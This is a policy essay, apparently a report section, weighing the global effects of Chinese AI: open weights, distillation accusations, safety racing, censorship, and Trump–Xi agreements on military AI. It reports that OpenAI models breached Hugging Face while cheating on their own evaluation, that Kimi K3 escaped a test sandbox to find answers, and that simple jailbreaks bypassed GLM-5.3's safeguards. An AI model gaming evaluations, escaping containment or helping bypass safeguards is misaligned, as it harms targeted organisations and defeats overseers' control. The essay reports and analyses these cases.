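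The comparison with colonialism also overlooks that European powers ruled their colonies by military force, whereas Kenya signed its contracts and refused the one at Olkaria. Defenders of the term reply that consent means little when there are only two or three suppliers, or when an unelected government gives it. That is a fair point about autocracies, but it would apply equally to an autocracy's own national AI project, because a ruler who builds a sovereign model can censor it without permission from an American or Chinese company.

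## Does China's AI development help or harm the world as a whole?

Chinese AI can help or harm organizations that don't use it, and they can't opt out of these effects. For example, a hospital in Peru that has never bought Chinese technology may pay less for an American model because cheaper Chinese ones exist. Criminals may also use a Chinese model to attack the hospital.

Most arguments about the effects of China's AI development aren't specific to China. Some are about open release and would apply equally to an open-weight model from France. Others are about competition and would apply to any two powers trying to overtake each other. The table separates these arguments by changing one fact at a time.

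| Argument | Does it apply to an open-weight French model? | Does it apply to a closed Chinese model? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition lowers prices | Yes | Yes | Competition |
| Others can build on published weights | Yes | No | Open release |
| No single country controls AI | Yes | Partly, since Beijing could cut users off | Competition and open release |
| Nobody can stop misuse at the source | Yes | No | Open release |
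| Developers cut safety work to keep up | Yes | Yes | Competition |
| An authoritarian state gains power | No | Yes | China |

### A second source of AI

Chinese competition probably lowers prices for people who use only American models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, so prices would have fallen somewhat without China.

Published research is a clearer benefit. DeepSeek described in detail how it trains models to reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, software scores each against the group's average, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. Ai2, the American institute behind the OLMo models, has since used this method. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that Chinese laboratories build on each other's work while the main American ones are "building in silos", as Stan (2026) reports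 in *American models broke into Hugging Face*. Chinese developers have also gained from research published abroad, including Google's 2017 paper on the design that nearly all language models use.

A second source also makes it harder for one government or a few companies to control AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, calls this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after Washington made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*, apparently a company statement, says that advanced AI should not be a privilege "subject to revocation at any moment".

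Critics can reply that Beijing might also revoke access, and its proposed export controls make that a real possibility. A second source of AI models also weakens any safety rule that only one country enforces. If Washington required American developers to block certain requests, a criminal could download a Chinese model that answers them.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a well-documented case of an open-weight model helping a defender. OpenAI models carried out the attack while trying to cheat on their own evaluation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made one of the site's machines run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

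Hugging Face's engineers had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The safeguards on American hosted models blocked the work, so the engineers ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company's systems.

*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the case as proof of the value of China's approach to AI. The case is better evidence for open weights than for China's approach, since an equally capable American open-weight model would have done the job. But Hugging Face may not have had an equally good American option, because CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

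Closed developers can also approve defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their strongest models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Registration is little help to a company that seeks it only once an attack has begun, and the company would still have to send its records outside. Hugging Face itself says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need one.

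The attackers in this case were closed American models, so keeping their weights private did not prevent the harm. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, misbehaved in a similar way in August when it escaped a test environment to look up the answers online, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once criminals have downloaded a model, its developer can't revoke their access, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to comply with harmful requests.

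Anthropic made this case against Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.3.

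Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, cites a claim that every few months leading AI companies or their allies ask the Trump administration to ban open-weight models. Jensen Huang wants more American open models, and his company, Nvidia, would sell the chips to run them. But other testers have also found GLM-5.3 capable. According to AsiaOne, the security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model.

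Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, replied that nobody had publicly blamed GLM-5.3 for a serious attack by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence of safety because victims often can't tell which model attacked them. Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it when it published its disclosure. *When guardrails go wrong*, another DeepLearning.AI article, argues that openness makes AI safer by exposing it to scrutiny. Scrutiny helps people find a model's faults, but it doesn't help them withdraw copies that criminals already have.

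Much depends on how long defenders can use a new ability before attackers get it. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 software flaws. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model in June 2026 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Based on the midpoints of those ranges, the defenders' head start shrank by about 30 percent. The Peruvian hospital may need longer than the remaining head start to install updates. It would face the same problem if an American company had published the weights.

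### How carefully do Chinese developers release models?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the testing, and the delay gave them some warning. But Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, with safeguards that Anthropic found easy to bypass.

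For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Safeguards that make a model refuse requests leave its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to stop the refusals. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to add it through further training, which takes more work.

Constantin reports the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

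| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, from July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, probably because a model that is good at writing software is also good at breaking it. An attacker who finds Kimi too weak can also download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash instead, so one developer's restraint protects the public only if other developers show it too. Even so, Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability for safety, and it built and tested a second version that shows how much ability the model lost.

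Moonshot had been less careful in July, when it released Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting attacks. But UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was much less capable of carrying out attacks than the best American models. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the American models reached step 28.5.

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI and Meta from the United States and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba from China, were all in the D range. The grades suggest that three American companies were ahead and the other two were no better than the Chinese ones. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which may put Chinese companies at a disadvantage if they report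 to regulators in private. The grades also predate the 2026 models.

### Training on American models' answers

American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training another model to imitate its answers. Many developers openly distill their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained six smaller models on R1's answers. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

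In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Account records are direct evidence, though outsiders can't check them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, an American software company, suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Resemblance between models would be weak evidence, because the web pages that developers train on contain a lot of text from ChatGPT and Claude. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for R1 in 2025, saying it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers.

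It is also unclear how much distillation contributes. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion, about 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the first stage of R1's training. But they could still have had a large effect, because good examples have more influence in the later stages, where developers use far less text.

Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance, Lawfare reports. His view carries weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed that it could. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain where the model was weak. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. American hosted models often refuse to write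 such attacks, which would leave a developer distilling them with few examples. But within three months, Moonshot had trained a model that was much better at hacking.

If Chinese companies did copy American models, as they are accused of doing, users around the world gain at first because they get similar abilities for less money. They could lose later if American companies invest less in research because others would get the rewards. Chinese models would also be a less reliable backup to American ones, since their progress would slow if American companies managed to block the copying. And a developer could copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. American companies trained their own models on books and websites without asking most of the authors, which weakens their moral complaint but not the argument about investment. Any company that is behind, including an American one, could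 copy the leader in the same way.

### Does rivalry make AI less safe?

A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team chooses how much care to take. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down, and only the fastest team wins. The risk of disaster grows when the teams are more hostile to each other, and can also grow when more teams take part. It also grows when the teams know how capable they all are, because teams that know they are evenly matched have the most to gain from taking less care.

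American policy shows some of this pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this has a reason to avoid rules that would slow its own companies. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) attributes slow American preparation for AI cyberattacks to infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure risk, neither of which China caused.

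Nobody seems to have measured how much safety work either country has given up because of the other. American companies would still race one another if China had no AI industry, though they might agree on a slower pace more easily under a single government. The decisions by Z.ai and Moonshot also show that companies under pressure sometimes accept setbacks for safety, which in Z.ai's case meant a two-week delay.

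### Power for an authoritarian state

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should stay ahead in AI so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them or use AI to repress their own people. This argument is about China itself, because it depends on how China is governed.

About one person in six lives in China, and the world's interests include theirs. AI can make censorship much cheaper. A censor who reads 1,000 posts a day would need a million working days to read a billion posts. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, so the model could process a billion posts of 100 tokens each for $150,000. But the Chinese state would have this ability even if no foreigner downloaded Qwen. Censorship is therefore a stronger argument against selling China the chips to develop AI than against using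 its free models.

A downloaded model gives Beijing much less power abroad than a police system or a hosted service does, except through any censorship that remains in the model's answers.

Supporters of a second source of AI reply that American control is dangerous too, and the Fable 5 order showed that Washington can cut off foreigners without warning. Amodei's side can answer that courts, elections and a free press restrain an American president more than anything restrains Xi. That is true, but they mainly protect Americans, and people in other countries, such as Kenya, can't vote in either the United States or China.

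People in other countries could have an open alternative without China playing a larger role. CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, by Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen, recommends more American support for open models, permissive licences and revised export controls. This would reduce Chinese influence but not misuse, since criminals could download the American models too.

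### Military AI and the Trump–Xi talks

A war between the United States and China that began with a software error could harm even countries that buy AI from neither. Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026.

After three days of talks in Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a model escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new official dialogue was due to meet by November.

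*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the outcome more cautiously, as an agreement to keep talking and to discuss how the two countries could notify each other of incidents. The summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes.

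It is unclear how much this covers, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Under the first phrase, a drone could not choose a target by itself, but under the second it could if a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour is involved in each decision but has only 36 seconds to make it, which may be too little to notice a mistake.

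*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding is broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be harder to check than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a drone that needs a person's approval can look the same as one that doesn't.

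Nothing officials have described would limit how either country trains or releases models. The talks did not end the dispute over chips either. Washington tightened its export rules days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. He also said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
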